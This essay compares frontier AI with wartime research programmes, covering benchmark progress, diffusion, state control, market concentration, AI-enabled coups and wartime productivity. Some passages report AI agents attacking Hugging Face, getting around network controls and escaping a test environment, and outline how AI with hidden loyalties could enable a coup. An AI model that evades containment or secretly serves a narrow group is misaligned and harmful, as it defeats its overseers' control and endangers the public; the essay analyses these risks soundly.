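AI models are improving very quickly, but from a lower starting point than the famous charts imply. No wartime programme has a comparable chart. Penicillin output doubled about every two months between 1942 and mid-1944, faster than any estimate for AI, but that rate measures factory production of a known drug.

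### Two tests from launch to ceiling

Developers also measure progress by how quickly models master tests that were once too hard for them. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, came out in March 2021, when the best model got about 7 percent right. A doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40 percent. Forecasters expected models to reach about 13 percent by June 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent that month, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 percent in September 2024, three and a half years after the test appeared.

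The test conditions changed, however. Minerva answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. With one try per problem, it scored 34 percent. OpenAI tested o1 on a subset of 500 problems instead of the full test set. By 2024 the problems had also been online for years, so some were probably in the training data.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC, a set of visual puzzles with coloured grids, in 2019. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent within the contest's spending limit and 88 percent with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it partly on ARC's public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored no more than 53 percent. By then Chollet's team had published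 a harder test.

ARC went from impossible to nearly solved over five years, but almost all of the gain came in the last few months. Anyone who had used ARC to measure AI progress in early 2024 would have concluded that there was barely any. The time it takes to beat a test depends heavily on how hard its designers made it, and a test can't measure progress beyond a perfect score. METR's open-ended scale is therefore more useful, despite its faults.

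### How many people use it

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Few products have spread so fast, but a large user base is easier to get than it used to be. Meta's Threads signed up 100 million people in five days in 2023, even though it was a copy of Twitter and not a major technological advance.

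Using household surveys, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. About 20 percent used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC, and about 30 percent used the internet at the same stage. But the figure for generative AI includes people who ask one question a week as well as programmers who run agents all day, and the economists estimated that workers used it in less than 6 percent of their working hours.

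The usual source for company adoption is a survey that the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It first asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from under 4 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. In late 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write adverts would now count. The share jumped to 17 or 18 percent. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows adoption nearly doubling in a few weeks, when only the wording had changed. McCrory's 2026 figure of one in five matches the broader wording, which suggests fairly slow growth since the change.

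The survey counts each firm equally, regardless of size. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that use it.

Revenue has grown faster than the number of firms. OpenAI reports that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion a year later and over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue is better evidence than sign-ups because customers have to keep deciding that the product is worth paying for. However, some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, which they may not be able to do for long.

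### Steam, electricity, computers and the internet

Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and British industry didn't get as much power from steam as from water until around 1830.

Economists cite electricity most often, because of Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took another twenty years to reach about half. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big productivity gains came much later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building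 to suit the work, which often meant waiting until the old factory wore out.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries for *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The delay has shrunk, from over a century for steamships to less than a decade for the internet, so AI's rapid spread continues an old trend. However, Comin and Hobijn mostly measured when a technology first arrived in a country, not when it became widely used, and a country can have its first power stations long before most homes have electric light.

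Any ranking of these technologies by speed depends on the starting date chosen for each. The table shows how long each took to reach about half of American homes or adults.

| | From first mass-market service or product | From founding research |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 43 years (1882–1925) | 94 years (1831–1925) |
| Personal computer | 19 years (1981–2000) | 54 years (1946–2000) |
| Internet | 5 years (1995–2000) | 31 years (1969–2000) |
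| Generative AI | 3 years (2022–2025) | 69 years (1956–2025) |

AI is the fastest of the four if measured from the release of ChatGPT, but slower than both computers and the internet if measured from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. Measured from the image-recognition contest of 2012, AI took 13 years to reach wide use. The internet took nine years from the public release of the World Wide Web in 1991.

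None of these dates is wrong, but a comparison should use dates that mark the same stage for each technology. People who say that AI spread faster than electricity usually count from 1882 for electricity and 2022 for AI, which is fair because both dates mark something the public could use. It would be unfair to count one from laboratory work and the other from a product.

Even with matching dates, the comparison favours AI because its users already had the equipment. A household that wanted electricity in 1900 needed a power station, a cable in the street and wiring in its walls. IBM's first PC cost $1,565, or more than $5,000 in today's money. People could try ChatGPT for free on phones they already had, so it could spread as fast as they heard about it.

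### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that easy access to AI is a poor guide to how soon it will change the economy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. Narayanan's slides of the same title add a fourth stage, in which people and organisations adapt to the products. A better model speeds up invention without making a hospital rewrite its procedures or a regulator approve a device any sooner.

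The delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect use in those areas to lag decades behind what the technology can do. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. Developers can't find such failures with a benchmark, so somebody has to try the tool in real hospitals, which is slow.

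The economist Amar Bhidé had made a related argument about technology in general in *The Venturesome Economy* (2008). He argued that an invention is worth little until "venturesome" customers risk trying it and work out what it is good for. Much of the know-how that makes a technology useful comes from these customers, who learn it on the job. Bhidé puts less weight on rules and more on practical experience, but he reaches a similar conclusion about speed.

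The wartime record partly supports this view. Secrecy kept the fuze out of the land war for nearly two years after it first worked at sea, and OSRD had to send scientists to the front because soldiers misused new equipment. But penicillin shows that institutions can move fast. OSRD's medical committee controlled the early supply and gave it to hospitals free, in return for a detailed report on each case. In about two years, its advisers collected reports on more than 10,000 patients, which gave doctors the real-world evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say takes so long to gather. Some of the limits on diffusion are therefore choices, which a government in a hurry can change.

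In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens, a critic of the "normal technology" view, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That's logically correct, but it isn't a reason to expect faster diffusion. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, comes closer to giving one. He calls the original "normal technology" essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, then weighs it against the possibility that models will build better models, which no car or power station could do.

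I think the strongest reply is that AI could do much of the work of adaptation itself. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories they went into, but an AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions. If it becomes good enough at this, adaptation, the slowest stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, will speed up along with the others. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from old ones.

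In 2026 the reply fits AI companies but is a poor description of most others. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. By mid-October more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once. But these researchers built the technology, don't pay retail prices for it, and work almost entirely in software. They still have to check the agents' results, and they think they are better than the agents at judging which ideas to pursue.

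Outside such companies, the evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Thompson quotes Chollet's remark that AI still can't perform a single job from 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". Most American firms don't report using AI, and cost and access can't explain much of that, because anyone with a phone can try it for free. Either the products aren't yet good enough for these firms' work, as Epoch's office tests suggest, or the firms haven't learned how to use them. A better model would fix only the first problem.

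## Who directs the work and who gains power from it

Wartime officials could get penicillin to hospitals quickly because the government controlled the early supply. No government has that kind of control over frontier AI, and this lack of control affects both how fast the technology spreads and who gains from it.

State direction is a matter of degree. The table breaks it into four questions and answers them for each effort.

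| | OSRD | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Congress | Congress, mostly without knowing what for | Investors and customers |
| Who chooses the problems? | Civilian scientists, with the Army and Navy | The Army, on scientists' advice | Company executives |
| Who owns the results? | Usually the contractors, with a free licence for defence | The government | The companies |
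| Who can stop the work? | Bush, the President or Congress | The President | The companies, and the government in part |

The Manhattan Project was a state project on all four counts. Even DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar and gave up its claim to patents. The scientists could resign, but they couldn't stop the project or decide how the bomb was used. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* gives the example of the Franck Report, in which physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and predicted much of the arms race that followed. The Army dropped two bombs on Japan despite their advice.

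OSRD is a less clear case. It spent public money, but professors and executives chose most of its projects, and their institutions carried them out.

In ownership, frontier AI is close to the opposite of the bomb project, though that could change a little. According to *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, a July 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI reportedly wants to reserve 5 percent of its shares for the public, perhaps through a government fund. The column compares this to the "golden shares" that give the Chinese Communist Party special votes and vetoes in technology companies. But the other shareholders could outvote a 5 percent holder on every decision if it lacked such rights.

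### What the American government controls

The Genesis Mission comes closest to a state AI programme. Trump's order gave the Energy Department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show that its new computing platform could work on one of them. Officials choose the problems and Congress pays, much as with OSRD. But Genesis applies AI to science rather than directing the development of frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't need its permission to train them.

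Government contracts give Washington some influence, though the sums are small. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At their full value, the four contracts together equal about a tenth of one percent of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

The department also has a stronger tool, the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make companies accept government orders for critical goods. In early 2026 the department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, according to a *Fortune* report reposted by SoylentNews. In *Fortune*'s view, using it would have amounted to "soft nationalization". At about the same time, someone asked OpenAI's head of national security partnerships whether the company's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department a human-level AI. She answered, "No,"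 and added, "We control which models we deploy." She described the present arrangement accurately, but a president determined to change it might succeed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that he had long thought it might be better if building such an AI were a government project.

Export controls are the government's most direct means of controlling AI, because they apply to chips, which officials can count. They have changed often. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued a rule against Chinese developers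 renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Both parties' leaders in the House want further limits in the annual defence bill.

The government also uses informal pressure. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Trump and Vice President Vance lobbied the board, which reinstated him in November, eleven days after his resignation. A state that can influence who runs the main supplier of AI chips has more power over the industry than its formal rules suggest, although that isn't the same as directing research.

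### The accord and the pauses

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make a committee of its board responsible for the whole system of supervision.

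Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose its own examiner and have a say in how its models are tested.

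In October the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December it met the accord's signatories and agreed some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large part of the computing power, aren't among them.

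The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, but its main targets are foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the department will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

A law could do more. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many of the accord's principles, and Democrats won large majorities in both houses in November. But Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protecting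 models from theft, could find enough support.

For now, companies make most decisions to pause AI development. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around network controls, and it reportedly dropped a release planned for October. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses set the companies back, so they weren't just publicity. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and no law had required it to ask anyone before resuming.

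A joint pause would be harder. In 1942 the government could order a project to stop, but rival companies that agree to slow down in 2026 could end up in court. An interviewer asked Altman whether he would press a red button that stopped OpenAI and all its competitors until they had made AI safe. He said the companies would need antitrust exemptions before they could begin such discussions. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, which relays the exchange, takes his answer as proof that he is a "lawyered-up billionaire". That seems unfair on this point, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, as Crowell & Moring report.

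### Businessmen in place of officials

Tooze bases his case against the comparison on this arrangement. He writes that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials led the work on the bomb. Nobody expected the makers of nuclear missiles to clash with Wall Street over safety. But when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe and called for control over the pace of development, people immediately suspected that they wanted regulation to protect a fragile monopoly.

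Tooze explains the difference historically. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy and opened an era of government-funded research at large universities. AI grew out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research spending had shifted from the public sector to the private. Technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, then increasingly raised money from financial markets as the race became more expensive.

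The Mint column reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It stresses that the government started and supervised the bomb project, and that it was trying to end a war in which an invasion of Japan might have caused millions of casualties. AI's developers, it argues, have no such excuse for hurrying. A few Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and Oppenheimer went ahead after colleagues had checked the calculations. The column contrasts this with AI's leaders, who continue to compete while accepting that their work may bring disaster.

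Both writers are right about who is in charge, but they oversimplify the 1940s. The column says the government understood exactly what it was doing, yet most of Congress didn't know what the project was, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Conflicts of interest existed then too. According to Gross and Sampat, the first members of the NDRC, which awarded the contracts, included the presidents of MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs and a physicist from Caltech. MIT, Caltech and Harvard became three of OSRD's largest university contractors. Its largest industrial contractor was Western Electric, which belonged to the same telephone group as Bell Labs.

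The best reply to Tooze starts from the fact that wartime research also relied on private institutions. He himself notes that much of the $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) America spent on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996 went to contractors who lobbied to keep the money coming. The government became the sole owner of the bomb because it chose to. It could take a much larger part in AI, through orders, chip controls or shares, and some executives seem willing. AI would then look more like the Manhattan Project, but the size of the technological advance would not change.

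Tooze's argument is strongest on who can stop the work. A president who halted AI development would risk a recession, which Roosevelt would not have risked by halting the bomb project, because so much investment now depends on AI and so many households own shares in the companies.

Other critics want the state to have more control. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, argues that AI should face restrictions similar to those on weaponizable nuclear material, since its own makers compare the two. But nuclear control works because bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are rare, expensive to make and measurable by inspectors. A finished AI model is a computer file, and the only comparable thing inspectors could monitor is the chips that run it.

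### Where the research money went

A research effort can concentrate research resources in a few laboratories, sales in a few companies, or military or political power in a small group. These need to be considered separately because one can happen without the others.

By the usual figures, ten institutions received about 60 percent of OSRD's research money, and MIT, Caltech and Harvard alone received nearly half. Ten states got 90 percent of the spending on both weapons and medicine, according to Gross and Sampat.

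The research money that went to industry was also concentrated in a few companies. *Economic Concentration and World War II*, a 1946 report to the Senate's small-business committee, examined about $1 billion of government research contracts with companies. Historians usually cite it as finding that 68 corporations received two thirds of the money, and that ten of them received about two fifths of the total.

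This made sense in wartime, when the work was urgent and people who already had laboratories could start sooner. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, thought it was a poor rule for peacetime. He wanted a national science foundation that answered to the President, spread its grants around the country and kept the patents from publicly funded research in public hands. Bush wanted scientists to run the foundation and pick the best research wherever it was, and he wanted to leave patents largely with the researchers and their employers.

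Truman vetoed a bill close to Bush's plan in 1947 because it would have given control of public money to people who didn't answer to him. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 with a director appointed by the President. But the foundation mostly funded the best proposals, as Bush had wanted, and left out the public ownership of patents that Kilgore had wanted. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health were paying for much of American research.

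Kilgore had identified a real problem. Gross and Sampat find that where OSRD's share of a county's patents in a technology was twice as high, patenting was about 30 percent higher by 1970, relative to before the war. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, electronics patenting rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell almost to its pre-war level, and by 1960, long after OSRD had closed, had reached ten times that level. Gross and Sampat suggest that disputes over who gets the money may be unavoidable, because research tends to concentrate where it was first funded.

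Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's percentage shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight, so a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers score 100. If MIT, Caltech and Harvard had split 48 percent of OSRD's money equally, they would have added 3 × 16², or 768, to the score. The actual total was higher because MIT got more than the other two, but it was probably not far above 1,000.

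The closest published figures for AI are the companies' investment plans. Amazon's $220 billion, Google's $205 billion, Microsoft's $170 billion and Meta's $145 billion are 29.7, 27.7, 23.0 and 19.6 percent of their combined total:

29.7² + 27.7² + 23.0² + 19.6² ≈ 2,560

Adding Oracle and SpaceX lowers the index to about 1,850, so the result depends a lot on the choice of companies. Counting all the world's data-centre owners would lower it further. With or without those two companies, ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than OSRD's research money was. However, data-centre owners often rent their hardware to developers, who choose the experiments.

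The more striking difference is that universities barely appear in the AI figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which draws on data from 500 large AI computers, reports that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Governments and universities held most of the rest. The United States had about 75 percent of that power and China 15 percent. The exact shares are uncertain because the sample covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity, but the shift towards companies is too large to be an accident of sampling. Since 2024 the National Science Foundation has lent computing time to academic researchers through a pilot scheme that Kilgore would have recognised, but the scheme is tiny compared with the companies' data centres.

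### Who sells the product

A company with a large share of the research may still have little power over customers. For sales, the most widely quoted shares come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), it estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Their contribution to the index is:

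40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

The remaining 12 percent can add at most 144 points. Under American regulators' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, and this one is well over that threshold. However, Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and the estimate is now a year old.

The index also doesn't measure how fast the leaders change. Menlo put OpenAI at 50 percent in 2023, Anthropic at 12 and Google at 7, which gives an index of at least 2,693. The two results are nearly the same, even though OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years and a rival that had been much smaller overtook it. Three large suppliers are less worrying if they keep displacing one another.

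Earlier general-purpose technologies produced more lasting monopolies.

| | Approximate share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| OSRD research money | three universities, nearly half | about 1,000 |
| AI data-centre spending, six companies, 2026 | Amazon, 24% | about 1,850 |
| Business spending on AI models, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | about 2,800 |
| American computers, mid-1960s | IBM, 70% | at least 4,900 |
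| American telephones, mid-20th century | Bell System, 80% | at least 6,400 |

The telephone industry shows how much law and patents affect who gains power from a technology. Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected his company until they expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered, and by 1907 they served about half of American telephones. Bell's company, by then called AT&T, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. It remained dominant until a court settlement broke it up in 1984.

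Electricity is harder to put in the table. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned industry. That national share understates their power, because a household could usually buy from only one supplier. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the largest groups, and state commissions regulated prices.

Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI than the bomb, because the grid began in the private sector, spread gradually, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Their essay, from about 2019, suggested that the whole world might take several decades to invest as much in AI as the Manhattan Project cost, a forecast that proved wrong. But the grid is still a good political comparison, because private owners built both systems first and public authorities argued about control later.

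AI companies don't have all of these advantages. Google patented the transformer but hasn't used the patent to shut out competitors. A business can often change AI suppliers by rewriting a small part of its software, whereas it could not change its telephone network or power station. Switching may become harder as companies build their procedures and records around one supplier's agents, much as IBM's customers stayed with IBM because their programs ran only on its machines.

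The suppliers behind the AI companies are closer to the old monopolies than the AI companies themselves, whose customers can switch from Claude to GPT in an afternoon. Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers buy from outside suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the great majority of the most advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

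### The atomic monopoly

The bomb gave the United States a more complete monopoly than any company has had. It was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* revisits the 1945 argument over whether one country should have that power. Truman proposed that the American government act as "trustees" of atomic energy. Freda Kirchwey, the magazine's editor, wanted a powerful international body in charge, while the physicist J. D. Bernal thought no government or group of governments should have it to themselves.

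American politicians also disagreed about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge. From January 1947, a five-member commission owned nearly all the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. The law also barred American officials from sharing what they knew, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

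The monopoly gave America less influence than one might expect. America had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that summer anyway. Secrecy also did not preserve the lead for long. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied so much detail that the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Even with the design, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and plutonium plants.

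AI's leaders have a much shorter lead than the United States had with the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union matched in four years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models that score within a few points of one another, and the American government estimated that Chinese developers were about nine months behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models anyone can download trailed the frontier by about three months on average, though the gap varies with each release and tends to look smaller on tests than in real work.

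A short lead may matter more in AI because the technology improves so quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month lead is nearly a fivefold difference:

2^(9 ÷ 4) ≈ 4.8

It's unclear whether that would give an army a fivefold advantage at anything, because nobody has a measure that converts AI test results into military strength, and armies need years to train with new equipment. On present evidence, AI hasn't shifted power between states as much as the bomb had by 1949. It could later, particularly through cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

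Within the United States, the bomb concentrated power in one person, since only the President can order a nuclear attack. War on the Rocks compares this with the position of AI chief executives, who decide alone whether to release models that other people might use to harm millions. The comparison is a useful warning about one-person decisions, but an executive who releases a model can't direct a particular attack as a president can, because strangers decide how to use the model. In most companies, a board can also remove the executive.

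### Rulers who need fewer people

The bomb changed how many people it takes to destroy a city. AI could change how many it takes to govern a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate.
2. These people can refuse, and that limits what rulers can do.
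3. AI could do enough of their work that a refusal would no longer matter.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to a small group, perhaps in secret.
5. A few people will control the most capable systems.

If all five are true, a small group could take power against the wishes of nearly everyone else.

Refusing to cooperate can stop someone from seizing power, as it did in Germany in 1920. That March, rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored him, the central bank wouldn't give him money and workers went on strike. He gave up within five days. Refusal doesn't always work, since many dictators have obtained cooperation through fear, but even they have to keep their police and army content.

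The claim that AI could replace all these people is a forecast. Present models can't do most office jobs from start to finish, and they can't patrol a street. But they are already fairly good at the kind of screen-based work involved in reading millions of private messages for signs of dissent, which once took a large secret police force. A ruler might therefore need fewer informers long before he could manage without soldiers.

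Someone planning a coup, like anyone else, could hardly count on perfect obedience from AI models, since OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents inside a test environment in July 2026. Safety researchers are trying to make models reliably controllable, but a developer who learned how to do this would also make it easier to build a model that secretly served its owner. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. The areas Crowell & Moring lists from the accord are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems, so the companies have made no specific promise to check for hidden loyalties.

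Competition is the most obvious objection to the last step. If three American companies and several Chinese ones have similar models, no single executive can overpower the rest, and a company caught helping a coup would face rivals with nearly equal tools. This is a good argument against a takeover by one company. It is weaker against a takeover by a head of government, who could buy from all of them, already commands an army, and can threaten suppliers that refuse, as the Defense Department threatened Anthropic.

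Models are also easy to copy, which helps spread power. The Soviet Union still had to build plutonium plants after stealing a bomb design, but anyone who obtains a finished model can run it at once on chips they already have. Citizens, courts and foreign governments could use copies to detect plots or defend their computers. But running a million copies at once takes a large data centre, which can't be copied the way a model can. If power comes to depend on how many agents someone can run, it will belong to whoever owns the chips, even if the models spread widely.

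Others object that the argument treats the public as passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this complaint about related scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI. He argues that these scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance, and that people will react to the expectation of advanced AI before it arrives. American politics in 2026 gives him some support. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development.

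The objection holds as long as resistance has some force. Strikes and mutinies succeed because somebody needs the workers and soldiers, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a time when nobody does. Public pressure is therefore a reason to expect that people will set limits before then, while officials still have to obey courts and companies still need their employees, but it offers little protection afterwards.

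## Effects on productivity and growth

If AI lets organisations manage with fewer people, the same output will take fewer hours of work, and measured productivity will rise. That has not clearly happened yet. The war's effect is also uncertain, because economic historians disagree about whether it made American industry more productive.

### Did the war raise productivity?

American productivity grew unusually fast in the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Robert Gordon calls this the Great Leap, and in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he argues that the war was perhaps its most important cause. Shipyards and aircraft factories learned to build with far fewer hours of labour. Gordon thinks the same was true across manufacturing, and that after the war firms kept what they had learned.

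Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, thinks the war set industry back. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. He concludes that most of the foundations of the postwar boom were in place by 1941.

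He chose 1941 and 1948 because both were close to peacetime years. Barely 5 percent of America's defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before Pearl Harbor. Field's method is the standard one, with capital given a weight of 0.3 and labour 0.7. An earlier version, Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, put output growth at 1.98 percent a year, growth in labour at 1.94 percent and growth in capital at 3.90 percent, which gave a fall in productivity of only 0.55 percent a year. He later added the factories that the government had built and owned, which raised capital growth to 6.75 percent:

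1.98 − (0.3 × 6.75) − (0.7 × 1.94) ≈ −1.40

The government's factories therefore account for the whole difference between the two estimates. Some were designed to make bombers or shells, and counting them as ordinary inputs in 1948 makes manufacturers look inefficient when they may just have had the wrong equipment. So productivity may have fallen by less than 1.4 percent a year, but even Field's earlier estimate is far from showing a large jump in productivity.

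In his 2022 book, he estimates that manufacturing productivity fell 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, though he considers figures from the war years less reliable. Together, the two rates mean that productivity had dropped by nearly a fifth by 1945 and had regained about half of the loss by 1948.

The fall was confined to manufacturing. Field estimated in a 2018 paper that productivity in the private economy outside farming rose by 1.29 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, mainly because of gains in retail and wholesale trade, railways, and electricity and gas companies. These businesses had received very little new equipment during the war and had to work with what they had.

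### Why factories could learn and still fall behind

Field argues that sudden changes in what factories made hurt wartime productivity. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats one of his peacetime examples, Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A. Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 because it had to refit its production line. Much of American industry went through a similar changeover in 1942 and had to switch back after the war. Shortages of rubber and other materials made the disruption worse, and firms hoarded whatever they could get.

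Workers got faster at building each ship or bomber, but most of what they learned applied only to that product, and the country had stopped making most of these products by the end of the war. Builders who couldn't get steel, for instance, developed kiln-dried wood roof supports, which were of little use once steel was available again.

Productivity could fall even while the cost of every product was falling. Field explains this with the example of a factory that builds B-24 bombers at a steadily falling cost, stops to refit, and then builds B-29s, which start out much more expensive but also get cheaper. Costs would be falling at almost any moment, but whether the factory became more productive overall depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much. If it was worth three B-24s, the price of bombers, adjusted for their value, hadn't risen, but if it was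 worth two, that price had gone up by half. No market existed to establish the bombers' relative value, and economists at the Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices were flat.

Gordon remains unconvinced. The contributors to a 2025 symposium on Field's book mostly accepted his argument but raised some doubts.

- Peter Meyer pointed to the inexperienced women, teenagers and older people who had joined the workforce. Field replies that women were often better at assembling small electrical parts, and that men's experience lost much of its value when the products changed. The objection is also weaker for 1948, when many of the temporary workers had left.
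- David Mitch thought the book was more about the difficulties of mobilising than about the postwar economy. Field answers that even if some industries did become more efficient during the war, they soon stopped making the goods they had learned to make.
- Hugh Rockoff suggested that the war gave engineers and managers lasting confidence. His father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board, filed 0.8 successful patents a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterwards. But Rockoff found no specific wartime lesson in the later patents, and he admits that the idea is hard to test.

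Vincent Geloso added figures from Canada that support Field.

### War production and wartime research

Field's figures mostly concern manufacturing. OSRD's research cost less than 0.1 percent of GDP a year, and its main civilian benefits could hardly have reached factories by 1948, since even the first transistor dates from December 1947. A country could therefore waste a great deal of effort building bombers and still gain from microwave research.

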